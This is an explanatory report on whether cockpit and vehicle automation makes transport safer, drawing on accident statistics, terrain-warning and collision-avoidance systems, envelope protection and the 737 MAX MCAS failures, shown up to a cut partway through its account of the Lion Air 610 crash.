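# Does more automation reduce safety? The 737 MAX accidents, the two-pilot record and the case for and against human intervention

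## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Automation in transport means a machine doing a task that a pilot or driver would otherwise do. Airliners have carried autopilots since the 1930s, and on many modern types computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Automation came later to cars. Many new cars brake by themselves before a collision, some steer themselves along a highway while the driver watches, and in several American cities robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

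Manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and safety researchers disagree about whether more automation would lower or raise accident rates. The dispute intensified after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### The two arguments

One side argues that because people make mistakes and most accidents involve one, fewer people at the controls should mean fewer accidents. Companies that want to build pilotless aircraft routinely make this argument, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. Lovgren, head of autonomy at Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, attributes 80 percent of accidents in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) to human error in *Autonomy is the Path to Everyday Aviation*. He writes that a pilot has to control the aircraft, talk to controllers, avoid traffic and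 watch for failures all at once. Wisk concludes elsewhere that by removing pilot error, "we're inherently making a safer system". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made the same case for cars in *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, attributing 94 percent of serious crashes to human error.

Lovgren also argues that, historically, flying became safer as cockpits became more automated. People who don't sell pilotless aircraft make this argument too. John Lauber, a former chief product safety officer at Airbus, says in Business Insider's *The Boeing 737 Max crashes have revived decades-old fears* that "properly done cockpit automation significantly enhances the safety of aircraft operations".

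The other side starts from the 737 MAX. Boeing had given the plane software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any input from the pilots. Three months after the second crash, Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, testified to Congress that MCAS could move part of the tail far enough to "overpower the pilots' ability to raise the nose" (Sullenberger, *Statement of Chesley B. “Sully” Sullenberger III*, 2019).

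The pilots' unions also cite the record of ordinary airline flying, in which two pilots share the work. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the world's largest pilots' union, calls commercial aviation the safest form of transportation and gives much of the credit to well-trained pilots. Writing for the union in *RCO Update*, Francis (2025) contrasts "a software patch" with two professionals who check each other and decide together. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined ALPA's campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, its civil aviation chair, Sara Nelson, said that "one pilot means no backup".

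The unions oppose two proposals. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have one pilot fly a large airliner alone for the whole flight.

Despite their slogans, both camps accept a role for automation and for people. In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, ALPA's president, Ambrosi (2024), says that pilots have long embraced technology that makes flying safer, and describes the autopilot as a tool that assists them. Wisk's finance chief, Painter (2025), told Congress in *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter* that remote crew members would supervise its aircraft. The camps disagree about whether automation should supplement or replace the people on board. Both have a financial interest in the answer. Lovgren writes that pilots can easily account for half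 the cost of an on-demand flight, and ALPA represents the people who would lose those jobs.

The evidence for each argument is also incomplete. The share of accidents that involve human error does not show how many accidents people prevent, or what new ones the automation replacing them would cause. The airline record that the unions cite comes from two-pilot crews working with a great deal of automation, so it cannot by itself show how much of the safety comes from the second pilot.

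### Stalls, autopilots and the two cockpit roles

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. This is different from the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack, because the air is meeting it from below. Lift increases with the angle of attack until, at a critical angle (often around 15 degrees), the air stops following the upper surface of the wing. Lift then falls and drag rises. Pilots call this a stall, and it has nothing to do with the engine stopping. They recover by lowering the nose, which makes the aircraft lose height.

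Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle of attack. A system that lowers the nose when the vanes show too large an angle can save an aircraft from a stall, but it can also cause a crash if a vane is faulty and the aircraft is near the ground.

An autopilot holds a height, heading or speed that the crew has chosen, or follows a route that the crew has entered. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) explains that fly-by-wire sends the pilots' control movements to computers instead of through direct mechanical linkages, and that the software can protect the aircraft from commands that would put it in an unsafe state. Engineers call this envelope protection. It can limit what the aircraft will do even when a pilot is flying by hand with the autopilot off.

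Airline crews divide the work into two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, and usually handles the radio and the checklists. A captain and a first officer commonly swap roles from one flight to the next. In the ITF statement, Ambrosi says this arrangement lets each pilot catch the other's mistakes, lets the two divide the work in an emergency, and lets either fly the aircraft alone if the other falls ill.

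### Four kinds of automation

People use the word automation for anything from a buzzer to a robotaxi. These systems can be sorted into four kinds by what the person still has to do.

| Kind | What the machine does | In aircraft | In cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alerts the person, who must act | Stick shaker | Blind-spot warning |
| Correcting | Steps in for a moment to prevent harm | Automatic ground collision avoidance | Automatic emergency braking |
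| Controlling | Performs a continuing task under supervision | Autopilot | Combined steering and speed control |
| Replacing | Does the whole job with no pilot or driver on board | Wisk's planned air taxi | Waymo's robotaxis |

They can fail in different ways. A stick shaker, which rattles the pilot's control column when the aircraft nears a stall, can at worst mislead or distract the pilot, though that can still be serious. Sullenberger testified that on both 737 MAX accident flights, a faulty sensor set off simultaneous false warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast.

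A system that corrects errors can also act when it should not. The military's ground collision avoidance system pulls a fighter away from terrain when the pilot does not, and Uber's *Fast-Forwarding to a Future of On-Demand Urban Air Transportation* (2016) credits it with saving F-16 pilots. MCAS was also designed to make corrections, but on the accident flights it activated when there was no error to correct.

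A subtler problem with controlling systems is that the person mostly watches but may have to step in at any moment. *Why Direct to Autonomy*, from the Airbus innovation center Acubed, points to research on vigilance decrement, the fading of attention in people who watch for rare events. It argues that the problem should be worse in aircraft than in cars because hazards are much rarer, and it recommends designing for full autonomy from the start. If that reasoning is right, safety might get worse as automation moves from helping to controlling, then improve once nobody has to stand by, so "more automation" would have no single effect on safety.

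The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has built a new system that raises the nose for takeoff and flies the initial climb without pilot input. Brazil's regulator certified it in late 2026. Daleo (2026) reports in *Pilot Union Opposes Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System* that ALPA opposes US certification, citing unproven safety benefits and the risks in an engine failure or windshear (a sudden change in the wind).

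For cars there is an official scale, which the engineering standards body SAE International maintains. In NHTSA's plain-language version it turns on who drives and who watches the road:

- **Level 0:** the driver does everything; the car may warn, or intervene for a moment in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the car helps continuously with steering or with speed; the driver drives and monitors.
- **Level 2:** the car helps continuously with both; the driver still drives and monitors. This is partial automation.
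- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in some conditions; the driver must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the car drives itself within a limited area and needs no driver there.
- **Level 5:** the car drives itself everywhere.

The scale measures how driving is divided between the driver and the system, and a higher level does not mean greater safety. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warnings because they do not do any of the driving or change the driver's role. A car with excellent emergency braking and no other assistance is Level 0. So a finding that "automation" prevents crashes may concern equipment that SAE would not classify as driving automation.

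### Measuring safety

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of flying or driving in which they could have happened. Anyone calculating one must choose which accidents to count and how to measure exposure.

How two regions compare on safety can depend on which accidents are counted. According to industry figures that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, Europe had 0.07 fatal accidents per million flights between 2014 and 2018 and North Asia had 0.08, which is hardly a difference. For all accidents, Europe's rate was 0.79, nearly twice North Asia's 0.43.

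This problem is worse with cars, because companies must report minor bumps involving automated vehicles that a human driver would never mention to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged only 22 percent of the reported Level 4 crash involvements to be police-reportable or possibly police-reportable. Comparing the full count with police records for human drivers would therefore overstate the Level 4 total more than fourfold.

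The denominator matters as much. Airline accidents cluster around takeoff and landing, so analysts usually count departures. A rate per mile makes long flights look safer than short ones, because the extra distance adds little risk. Road deaths are usually measured per mile. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that US traffic deaths fell by 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026 while driving increased, so the rate fell slightly faster, to 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. Uber's paper implies a rate for driving of about 0.6 per 100 million *passenger* miles. Part of the gap comes from the unit, because a car that takes two people one mile adds one vehicle mile and two passenger miles. The years and the deaths counted may differ too.

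Chance also affects accident records, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can greatly change the measured rate. If an aircraft type has had two, the number expected from its true risk could, with 95 percent confidence, be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. Even after *n* flights without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb. The worldwide fatal accident rate for 2014 to 2018 was 0.21 per million flights, so a new way of flying would need about 14 million flights without a fatal accident before its record alone showed that it was no worse. For cars, the equivalent is roughly 300 million miles without a death.

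The hardest part is finding a fair comparison. Newer aircraft tend to have more automation, but they also have newer engines, and they may fly for airlines with better training, on routes with better radar and weather forecasts. Any of these could lower the accident rate, a problem statisticians call confounding. For example, Uber's paper describes a plan to make air taxis four times as safe as existing commuter and charter flights. Uber expects half of that improvement to come from flying in cities, with live weather data and air traffic control, instead of places like Alaska. Someone who later compared the two accident rates could easily attribute the whole improvement to automation.

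Suppose human drivers and automated cars each cover 10 million miles, but the automated cars drive mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer.

| | Highway | City | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 crashes in 5 million miles | 25 crashes in 5 million miles | 3.0 per million miles |
| Automated cars | 18 crashes in 9 million miles | 6 crashes in 1 million miles | 2.4 per million miles |

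On highways, the automated cars crash twice as often as people do, and in the city they crash 20 percent more often. They look 20 percent safer overall only because of where they drive.

Because rates leave many questions unanswered, researchers also use accident investigations and simulator experiments. Investigators can trace how a particular machine and crew failed together, but they start from flights that went wrong and so miss most of the errors that somebody caught in time. In a simulator, researchers can run a proper experiment by giving many crews the same failure, but the pilots are expecting trouble. Sullenberger tried the 737 MAX accident scenarios in a simulator and said that, even knowing what was coming, he could see how the crews might have run out of time and altitude.

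## Did flying get safer as airliners became more automated?

Flying became far safer during the decades when airliners became more automated. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets since 1959, of which 31 happened in the ten years to 2025. Based on its regional figures, airlines made about 290 million flights in these jets during those ten years, which works out to roughly one fatal accident per nine million flights. That rate is 60 percent lower than in the previous ten years.

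The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts turboprops as well as jets, and its accident rates are higher. IATA (2026) reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012 to 2016. *The Safety Paradox*, by IATA's director of safety (Searle, 2026), covers a longer period and counts all accidents, fatal or not. It reports one per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025.

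Progress on that broader measure has slowed. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives 1.06 accidents per million flights in 2017 and 1.32 in 2025, with rises and falls in between. Inflation hides some of the improvement. IATA counts an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million and has not raised that threshold since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify.

Sources differ on the number of fatal accidents in 2025. The table includes figures from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) and from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

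| Source | Aircraft and flights covered | Flights | Fatal accidents | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Large Western-built jets | 33.1 million | 3 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets with over 40 seats | 35.2 million | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, jets and turboprops | 38 million | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Passenger and cargo flights, jets and turboprops | 38.7 million | 8 | 0.21 |

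Both manufacturers leave out the worst crash of 2025, Air India Flight 171, because they exclude accidents whose cause investigators have not yet classified. The Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff in June, killing 260 people.

No comparable rate is available for 2026 yet. Travel Radar (2026), a travel news site, reported partway through the year that fatal accidents were up but deaths were down. In March, a regional jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died, according to Flight Safety Australia.

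### Four generations of jet

Airbus makes the most direct case for automation. It sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives accident rates per million flights, averaged over ten years. The last two columns cover the accident types that Airbus says newer technology has done most to prevent. In a loss of control, the crew can no longer control the aircraft in flight, often because it has stalled. In controlled flight into terrain, the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually without realizing they are about to hit it.

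| Generation | What was new | Ten years ending | All fatal accidents | Loss of control | Into terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from 1952) | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | about 1981 | 2.45 | not given | not given |
| 2 (from 1964) | Better autopilots, automatic throttle | about 2008 | 1.11 | 0.34 | at least 0.30 |
| 3 (from 1980) | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warning | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
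| 4 (from 1988) | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 2025 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it introduced the fourth generation with the A320, and its aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. But it attributes part of the fall in the accident rate to regulation, training and safety culture.

The table's rate for the first generation also comes from the 1970s and the fourth's from the past ten years, so the sixtyfold gap between them includes the effects of everything else that changed in aviation. Only the third and fourth generations' rates cover the same years, and they differ about threefold.

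Some of that threefold gap has little to do with fly-by-wire. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counts for 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. A 20-year-old regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, a 32-year-old Boeing 747 freighter veered off a runway in Hong Kong, and an engine came off a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter in Louisville. Envelope protection would have helped little in any of them. Airbus also puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so two crashes in which automation pushed the nose down count against the less automated group.

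Leaving out Air India 171 makes less difference. Fourth-generation jets made roughly 160 million flights in the ten years, so counting it would raise their fatal accident rate by less than 0.01 per million flights.

### Terrain warning

The first terrain warning systems, from the 1970s, used a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground and times the echo. A computer checked how quickly the aircraft's height above the ground was decreasing and whether the wheels and flaps were set for landing. If the height was decreasing too fast, a recorded voice told the crew to pull up.

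The altimeter pointed down, so it could not detect a mountain ahead until the ground began to rise beneath the aircraft. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the warning began. The crash killed 159 people.

The systems that followed, known as TAWS (terrain awareness and warning systems), look ahead:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position from GPS and finds it on a stored map of the world's terrain.
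2. It projects the flight path forward and checks whether it meets high ground.
3. It alerts the crew about a minute before a predicted impact, and tells them to pull up about 30 seconds before.
4. The pilots apply full power and climb.

The machine detects the danger, but on most airliners only the pilots can avoid it.

Airbus reports that the rate of fatal terrain accidents fell by 94 percent in 20 years, from 0.12 to 0.007 per million flights. Over the same period, the share of flights by aircraft with a terrain warning system (TAWS) and a navigation computer rose from 68 to 99 percent. Airbus also reports that the terrain accident rate is 87 percent lower for third-generation airliners than for second-generation ones.

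If equipment accounts for all of that 87 percent, raising the equipped share from 68 to 99 percent should have cut the overall rate by about 66 percent. This is a rough estimate, since it combines ten-year accident rates with single-year shares. The rest of the fall must have other causes, which may include satellite navigation and safer approach routes, or the replacement of older warning systems with ones that look ahead.

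Even so, the evidence for terrain warning is strong, because the system addresses one kind of accident and that kind has almost disappeared among large jets. Boeing's regional tables show one in the past ten years. Turboprops still have such accidents. According to IATA, one flew into the ground in the former Soviet region in 2025, killing 48 people.

GPS spoofing, the broadcasting of fake satellite signals, is also a growing problem for TAWS. IATA reports that it rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025. Spoofing can make an aircraft compute the wrong position and give false terrain warnings, and crews who hear many of these may be slower to respond to a real one.

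### How TCAS keeps aircraft apart

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. The US Congress required it on airliners after an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people.

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when queried. TCAS queries nearby transponders about once a second. It calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the delay before each reply, and the reply contains that aircraft's altitude. By repeating the measurement, TCAS calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing and how long until they are nearest each other.

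At cruising height, the collision-avoidance system TCAS first alerts the crew to another aircraft about 48 seconds before the two are predicted to be closest. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a command to climb or descend. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 960 knots cover 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are still about nine miles apart when the command comes. If both have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends. On most airliners the pilots fly the maneuver by hand, but on some newer ones the autopilot can do it.

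It is hard to tell from accident rates how many lives TCAS has saved, because collisions between airliners were already rare before it was introduced. Two collisions since then suggest that it works when the equipment is functioning and both crews follow its instructions. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing 154 people. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, so neither crew got a warning. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb.

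TCAS is designed not to give climb or descend commands below about 1,000 feet, because descending there would be dangerous and alerts would be common near airports. The regional jet near Washington was at about 300 feet when it hit the helicopter, so its crew got a traffic alert but no command. This collision is the only fatal mid-air one Boeing lists for the past ten years. FlightGlobal blames it on "appallingly risky airspace design", with helicopter routes beside or overlapping the approach to the runway.

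TCAS maneuvers can also hurt people. In two of the 36 accidents to large jets in 2025, an aircraft responded to a TCAS command at cruise and someone on board was seriously injured.

### Envelope protection, hard and soft

Terrain warning and TCAS leave the flying to the crew in most aircraft. Envelope protection goes further.

Pilots of a fly-by-wire Airbus steer with a small sidestick. Suppose one of them keeps pulling back as the aircraft slows:

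1. The flight computers compare the angle of attack with the angle at which the wing would stall.
2. As the aircraft nears that angle, the computers stop trimming the nose up. From then on, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack directly.
3. If the angle keeps growing, the engines go to full power automatically.
4. With the stick fully back, the aircraft holds an angle just short of the stall. Pulling harder has no further effect.

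Similar limits stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity). Pilots call these hard limits because they can't exceed them, however hard they move the stick, while the system is working normally.

Boeing uses soft limits on its fly-by-wire 777 and 787. As the aircraft nears a stall or banks too steeply, the controls get heavier and push back, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limits.

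Defenders of soft limits argue that a pilot may have to risk damaging an aircraft to save it. Their best-known example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have slowed the recovery. Defenders of hard limits reply that a limit on bank would have made the aircraft less likely to roll into the dive. Hard limits also help when a crew has to climb away from a mountain, because the pilot can pull all the way back at once without fear of stalling.

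Both designs depend on good sensor data. An Airbus has three angle-of-attack vanes, and its computers reject one that disagrees with the other two. But if two vanes freeze at the same wrong angle, the computers may reject the good one. When the computers can't identify reliable data, they switch to a simpler mode with weaker protections or none, and the crew must avoid a stall themselves.

According to Airbus, the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents over each generation's whole history is 91 percent lower for fourth-generation jets than for third-generation jets. Airbus counts no such accidents for the fourth generation in the past ten years. At the third generation's recent rate of 0.06 per million flights, the fourth generation's roughly 160 million flights would have produced about ten, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

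Newer aircraft might, however, have fewer accidents for reasons other than envelope protection. One way to check is to look at runway accidents, because envelope protection does little to keep an aircraft on the runway and only 18 percent of the world's fleet has the Airbus system that warns of an overrun. Fourth-generation aircraft still run off runways at a rate 60 percent below that of third-generation aircraft. If that difference reflects a general advantage of newer aircraft and the airlines that fly them, the same advantage explains much of the gap in loss-of-control accidents, but those accidents would still be about 78 percent rarer than it predicts. This estimate is rough, partly because Airbus credits fly-by-wire with some of the runway improvement too.

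None of these figures shows whether hard or soft limits are safer, because Airbus puts the Boeing 777 and 787 in the same generation as its own jets and does not report their rates separately.

### What else changed

The three systems arrived alongside better engines, weather radar and other improvements. Simulators let pilots practice emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines taught crews to speak up and share decisions, a practice known as crew resource management. Confidential reporting let airlines learn from mistakes that had not caused a crash. The Flight Safety Foundation also credits industry-wide work on fatigue and runway safety.

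The history of the Boeing 737 helps separate the effect of envelope protection from that of other automation, because Boeing has built the 737 since the 1960s without giving it a full fly-by-wire system like the A320's. The table uses Boeing's figures to show how often each version of the 737 and the A320 family had a crash that both killed someone and destroyed the aircraft. It leaves out the 737 MAX and the latest A320s.

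| Aircraft | In service from | Fly-by-wire with hard limits | Fatal hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | No | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | No | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | No | 0.08 |
| A320 family | 1988 | Yes | 0.07 |

The 737's accident rate fell more than tenfold between its first and third versions, though neither had envelope protection. Other automation may have contributed, since the later versions had navigation computers, terrain warning and a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS).

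The third version's rate is also almost the same as that of the A320 family, which does similar work for similar airlines. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the A320, which entered service ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous. It also rests on only 14 fatal hull losses for the A320 family and 11 for the 737, so the true rates could differ twofold in either direction. Envelope protection may well prevent many stalls, but its benefit is hard to see in the overall rates.

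The airline also matters a great deal. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 3.09. Part of that gap comes from the aircraft, because non-members fly more turboprops, which have more accidents per flight than jets. But IATA reports that turboprops flown by its members had 1.16 accidents per million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with 3.70 for turboprops worldwide. The members' turboprop rate was close to the worldwide rate for jets, 0.98.

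Jets show a similar pattern by region. Over those five years, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, nearly forty times the North Asian rate of 0.14, though the African figure comes from only about three accidents a year. Maintenance, training, airports and oversight probably explain much more of the gap than cockpit technology does. If airlines in safer regions also buy newer jets, some of the safety difference between jet generations is due to the airlines that fly them.

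### How much of the fall belongs to automation?

The evidence that automation made flying safer is strongest for terrain warning systems. At today's traffic, the fall in the rate of terrain accidents over 20 years means about four fewer fatal accidents a year. If the rough estimate above is right, the spread of these systems accounts for about two-thirds of that reduction.

Envelope protection probably explains much of the decline in loss-of-control accidents, but it cannot explain all of it. Airbus reports that the rate fell 72 percent in 20 years. Fly-by-wire jets made 59 percent of flights in 2025. Even if envelope protection caused the whole 91 percent gap between these jets and the previous generation, moving that share of flights onto protected aircraft would cut the overall rate by only about 54 percent. The actual effect would be smaller, because some of the fleet already had fly-by-wire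 at the start of the period. The retirement of the oldest jets and better training are likely reasons for the rest of the decline.

TCAS almost certainly prevents collisions, but collisions were too rare before its introduction to estimate how many. Autopilots and navigation computers are even harder to assess, because they were introduced alongside other changes and help with almost every part of a flight. They may have prevented many accidents, but the published rates do not separate their effect from that of the other changes.

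The first big improvement in safety came before airliners had terrain warning, TCAS or envelope protection. Boeing describes dramatic reductions in the fatal accident rate during the first decade of jet travel.

The record is therefore good evidence for adding particular automated systems to an airliner with a trained crew. It is much weaker evidence for removing the crew, because terrain warning systems and TCAS mostly work by alerting pilots to danger in time for them to act.

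## What went wrong in the two 737 MAX crashes?

MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail without pilot input, unlike a terrain warning system, which only alerts the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. On both accident flights that sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a version of the Airbus A320 with new engines. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. At a large angle of attack, the engine casings produce some lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, which tends to raise the nose.

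Under certification rules, an aircraft must require a steadily harder pull on the control column as it nears a stall, so that pilots don't drift into one without noticing. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that the MAX's new engines made the pull lighter in some maneuvers. MCAS restored the heavier feel by tilting the tail to push the nose down. Boeing intended it to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, not to prevent stalls as Airbus' envelope protection does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later found the aircraft stable with or without MCAS.

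That similarity was worth a lot of money because it would let airlines move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator sessions. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX wrote about such a requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

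In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS would work in the background, in conditions that airline pilots almost never meet. So when the first MAXs entered service in 2017, their pilots had no description of it.

### How it worked

Two kinds of surface on a 737's tail raise or lower the nose. The elevators, along the rear edge, follow the control column. The stabilizer, the much larger surface in front of them, tilts slowly to keep the aircraft in trim, meaning the aircraft holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling the column. Pilots tilt the stabilizer with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by turning a wheel beside their knees. If the stabilizer tilts too far, even a hard pull on the column can't make up for it.

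MCAS used the same motor:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a flight control computer read the angle of attack from one vane. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but the computer used only its own.
2. If the angle was too large, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took about nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the thumb switches, MCAS stopped.
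4. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could start again. If the angle still appeared too large, it tilted the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

Nothing limited how many times MCAS could activate. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the stabilizer's range as 0 to 17 units, with 0 fully nose-down and 5.6 a normal setting for takeoff. One unit is one degree. Two full activations of 2.5 degrees each, without any correction, would therefore move the stabilizer from its takeoff setting to 0.6, almost fully nose-down.

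Boeing had originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when both the g-load and the angle of attack were high. Flight tests then showed that the column also felt too light near a stall at low speed. Slower air pushes less on the tail, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-load condition, which left the angle-of-attack reading as the only trigger.

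Boeing also changed how pilots could stop unwanted trim. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the motor if it was trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still cut power to the motor with two cut-out switches on the center console. On earlier models, one of them disabled only the automatic trim, so pilots could keep trimming with their thumb switches. On the MAX, either cut-out switch disabled the thumb switches as well, so pilots could trim only by turning the wheel by hand.

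### Boeing's safety assessment

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the result "major" in normal flight, a category for failures that increase the crew's workload but that the crew can still handle. The rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a system with one sensor can meet that standard. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", the limit would have been about once in a billion flight hours, and the rules would have prohibited a design in which a single fault could cause it.

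The milder rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the unwanted trim and start correcting it within about four seconds, then use the cut-out switches if it persisted. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct the trim each time. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions about response times.

Boeing's simulator tests did not check the assumption properly because engineers moved the stabilizer without simulating a failed vane. The test pilots therefore got none of the false warnings that a failed vane sets off. Boeing also had a sign that four seconds might be too short. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic.

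### The flight that survived

On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop in Florida had calibrated the replacement incorrectly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The KNKT investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had tested it properly after installing it.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. As it took off, the captain's stick shaker started and did not stop, and the two pilots' airspeed displays disagreed. The captain compared both displays with the standby instrument, worked out that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, the nose-down trim began, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cut-out switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off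 again. The crew flew the rest of the way to Jakarta by hand, using the trim wheel.

An off-duty pilot was sitting in the cockpit jump seat, and Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that he had diagnosed the problem and told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. He didn't have to fly the aircraft or answer the radio. We can't tell from one flight whether the other two pilots would have found the solution without him. They also had other advantages over the crew that died the next morning, because the pilot with the reliable instruments was flying and they stopped MCAS after only a few activations.

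The captain's maintenance log entry left out the most important facts, which were that the stick shaker had activated and that the crew had used the cut-out switches. He reported only a warning light and disagreeing speed and altitude readings. Mechanics in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and found no fault in a ground test. A warning that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed would have pointed them to the sensor. Boeing had intended every MAX to have that alert, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

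### Lion Air Flight 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The KNKT's flight-recorder timeline shows the 21-degree difference between the vanes while the aircraft was still on the runway. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted.

The first officer told the captain that their airspeed readings disagreed and asked whether he wanted to return to the airport. The captain did not answer. Their altitude readings disagreed too, and the first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots are supposed to memorize, but the first officer did not respond.

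The flaps finished retracting just under two minutes after liftoff. The nose-down trim ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain ordered the flaps out again and trimmed the nose up.

Extending the flaps held MCAS off for more than two minutes, because it worked only with the flaps up. Nothing suggests that the pilots knew why. The flaps then retracted again, with no discussion captured on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

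MCAS activated 21 times in the next five minutes or so. Each time, the captain used his thumb switches to raise the nose again, and he usually recovered most of the trim. He kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The captain had called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer took about a minute to find and then read aloud. That checklist did not deal with the trim. The first officer was also answering controllers, who gave the crew half a dozen heading changes.

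About ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take over. Investigators recorded no warning from the captain about how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed up for three seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units. After that he used the switches mostly in bursts of one or two seconds, too short to undo what MCAS was doing:

| Time after handover request | MCAS trims nose-down for | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
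|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | not given |
| 27 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.9 units (after a brief correction) | 65 pounds |
| 39 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 55 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

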